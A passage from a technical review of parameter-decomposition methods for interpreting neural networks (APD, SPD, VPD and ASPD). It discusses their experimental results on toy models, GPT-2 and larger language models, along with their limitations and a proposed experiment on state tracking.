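where $q$ is the share of one piece's important positions at which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 20$, they merge if $q$ is above about 75%.

This criterion compares importance only at the same token position, which Bushnaq and colleagues list as a limitation. The limitation would be serious for an iteration head, because the value matrix acts at the position of the input $x_t$, while the output matrix and the MLP act at the latest token. Even if all three implemented the next-state function together, the criterion would provide no basis for grouping the value matrix's pieces with the others. The researchers also left the embedding and unembedding whole, so the method as published could miss two of the matrices in the joint implementation that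 Cabannes and colleagues reported.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link pieces by what they write and read instead. If $e_1$ is the strength with which piece 1 writes along $u_1$, and piece 2 reads along $v_2$, their score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,g_2\, e_1\,]\;\langle u_1, v_2\rangle.$$

The connection score is large if the two pieces are active on the same data and the first writes in a direction that the second reads. The researchers use separate formulas for query-key pairs, because queries and keys combine in the attention score instead of acting in sequence. The connection score can be used to rank likely connections, but not to determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

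### Models with known answers

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In one, a network squeezes many input features through a narrower layer, and APD found one component per feature. In another, a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the components matched the individual functions. The third test is the closest to a shared next-state function because the network spreads its functions over several layers. APD again recovered a component for each function, including those that crossed layers, with small errors.

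SPD recovered the right pieces in all three networks and in two harder ones where APD struggled, including a deeper version of the cross-layer network. The experiments used the known answer to group the pieces, so they test the splitting but not the grouping.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer, and no MLPs. In each sequence, a special token appears at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to repeat the token that followed the first occurrence. This task requires an induction head, the two-step circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in models that estimated transition probabilities from the prompt.

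The decomposition had a single piece in each layer's query and key matrices and in the first value matrix. The second value matrix had 11, of which about five were active at the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith suggest that one direction isn't enough to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The pieces were active almost only at the positions where the two-step circuit needs them. The split model gave nearly the same answers as the original, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably, with an average KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. This may be harmless, because most positions in the first layer don't affect the answer, but it shows that a split model can closely match the original's outputs without matching its internal computation as closely.

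Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 pieces were active. Suppressing two of them in the first layer's MLP, one active on "obe" and one on "Bryant", sharply lowered the probability of "basketball", and suppressing one active on "Woods" did the same for "golf". The edited model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer. With so little data, almost all the pieces are inactive, and training can give them new computations that the original model never had. To discourage this, they masked a random subset of the layers at each step.

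### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 pieces were important at any one token.

The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

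| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

So the pieces that count as important account for most of the model's behaviour but much less of what it learned late in training.

Attention pieces usually spanned several heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. A search that tests one head at a time, like those in several earlier sections, would find only fragments of this behaviour.

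Closing a bracket is the nearest thing in the paper to tracking a state, since the model has to remember which kind of bracket is open. After "< u , v" the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. The circuit that Bushnaq and colleagues extracted for this prediction has 158 pieces, in attention and MLP matrices throughout the model. They then ablated parts of it in the original model:

| Ablated pieces | Probability of ">" |
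|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Attention output, second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention output, third layer | 0.02 |
| Attention output, fourth layer (all but one piece) | 0.498 |
| One MLP output piece, third layer | 0.243 |
| One MLP output piece, fourth layer | 0.158 |
| Both of these MLP pieces | 0.046 |

Without the two MLP pieces, the model shifted its prediction to other closing symbols such as ")". It still tracked that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. The grouping algorithm also joined one piece of the second layer's value matrix with two pieces of the third layer's value matrix. All three are important mainly on opening angle brackets. This group is a small example of a component that spans two matrices, though it marks the input rather than computing a new state.

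The search for circuits also showed that a circuit can work alone but fail when other parts of the network are partly active. On "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces active, the probability rose to 0.895, but when an adversary could switch the other pieces partly back on, it fell below 0.0005. A circuit that withstood this much better had 150 pieces. The six are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. Many earlier methods keep a small set of parts and remove everything else at once, so the circuits they find may have the same weakness.

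These circuits also show only how strongly one piece influenced another on a given prompt. They summarise each nonlinear interaction as a single number, which Bushnaq and colleagues stress is not a full account of the computation. This is a serious limitation for studying next-state functions, where the goal is to find how the old state and the input interact.

To test editing, the researchers took one piece of the third layer's MLP output matrix, which was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes to so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", and compared this edit with low-rank adapters trained to do the same. An adapter trained on 10 examples did less damage to nearby text than the manual edit but more damage elsewhere, and one trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers say they deliberately picked a favourable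 case, so the test shows that such edits are possible but not that they beat ordinary training.

### Larger models

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD is hard to scale because most of its training signal comes from the model's final output, which may be many layers after the matrix being split. Their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output. It also ties each piece to one feature of the model's activations by using the same code to reconstruct the activations and to switch the pieces on and off.

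The comparison used one matrix from each of three models. The interpretability test gave a language model four text examples on which one piece was active and a fifth from another piece's examples, and the language model had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing scores 0.2. The editing test removed the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and compared how selective the change was with the selectivity of removing random pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

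| Model and matrix | Odd one out: ASPD | Odd one out: VPD | Editing: ASPD | Editing: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

VPD scored close to chance on the two larger models. Adding the local training signal raised its interpretability score only slightly, to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen.

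In exchange, ASPD gives up the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the unused ones be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out. But the first requirement, faithfulness, is what makes a decomposition describe the model's own weights. Without it, the pieces might describe a different way of turning the same activations into the same outputs. The editing results are some evidence against this, because they come from changes to the real weight matrix.

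The researchers also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. They then looked for a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found pieces that matched the roles earlier researchers had given to whole heads, and the read-write score linked pieces in different layers. Removing one query piece and one key piece from a head that steers attention away from the repeated name suppressed most of that head's characteristic attention. These results show that the method can follow a function across matrices, but the researchers already knew the circuit and which heads to examine.

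*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B. It rewrites each weight matrix as a set of units with few connections in and out, and one version needs only the weights and no data. It aims to extract small circuits efficiently, but Cao and colleagues consider its units less interpretable.

### Cost, settings and uniqueness

Rank-one pieces solved APD's memory problem, but VPD still takes a lot of compute. The network that predicts importance has eight layers and a width of 2,048. Based on these dimensions, it has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to split. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that better designs will reduce the compute needed, and suggest decomposing a model only on the data relevant to one question.

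SPD removed the need to fix the number of active components, but other settings remain. The guide to VPD names six that usually need adjusting for a new model, three of which need the most work. The number of available pieces turned out not to matter much. When the researchers varied it from half to four times the usual number, the decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces each time. Transcoders, a common alternative that replaces each MLP with a wider and sparser network, used more units whenever more were available.

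VPD's resistance to adversarial masks is limited too. The KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to improve on this, but they argue that complete resistance isn't the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that are effectively idle.

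The most serious objection is that there may be no single correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole pieces, compared with 0.01 before training and 1 for a perfect match. It was about 0.5 when the read and write directions were compared separately. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 on a version of this test adapted to them. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that agreement between runs is desirable but matters less than faithfulness, and that a network may have a whole range of equally good decompositions. That answer is reasonable if the goal is to predict what an edit will do. But if the goal is to find which matrices hold a rule, having many good decompositions is a problem unless they all divide the rule in a similar way,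 which nobody seems to have checked.

Cao and colleagues raise the same objection and use the model's activations to narrow the choice. All of these methods depend on data to some extent. In the two-by-two example, the second split would be better if the layer received only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The freedom to move a linear map from a head's value matrix to its output matrix is a mostly harmless source of ambiguity. The move changes the directions in which value pieces write and output pieces read, but every masked combination of the pieces keeps the same product, so the same pieces are important on the same inputs.

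Another objection is that networks use the same weights for several computations at once, so there may be no separate parts to find. In a LessWrong discussion of SPD, *Paper Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one commenter replied that circuits can interfere with each other and still correspond to distinct vectors in the space of weights. The commenter argued that although a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, a network can't contain more circuits than it has weights.

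### What a decomposition of a state-tracking model might show

No one appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a model trained on state tracking, or even on modular addition. The closest small example is Christensen and Smith's induction-head model, which does a single lookup in its prompt rather than applying a rule stored in its weights.

Even a successful decomposition might not return a next-state function as one component, because these methods separate parts of a network that different inputs use. In a parity model, a piece that matters only when the old state and the input are both 1 could form its own component, so the rule might be split into one component per entry of its table. By contrast, the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses its five frequencies on every pair of numbers. The grouping algorithm merges pieces that are always important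 together, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the five frequencies could end up in a single component even though they are clearly distinct in the weights.

A model trained on both copying and parity, with a marker for the task, would be a better subject. The pieces that find $x_t$ should be important in both tasks, and the pieces that implement the parity rule should be important only in parity. If the parity pieces were all in the second MLP, this would support the idea that one matrix block holds the rule. If they also included pieces of the value, output and unembedding matrices, and removing them damaged parity but not copying, that would be direct evidence that several matrices implement the rule together. The experiment would require decomposing the unembedding as well as the other matrices, and linking pieces across token positions.
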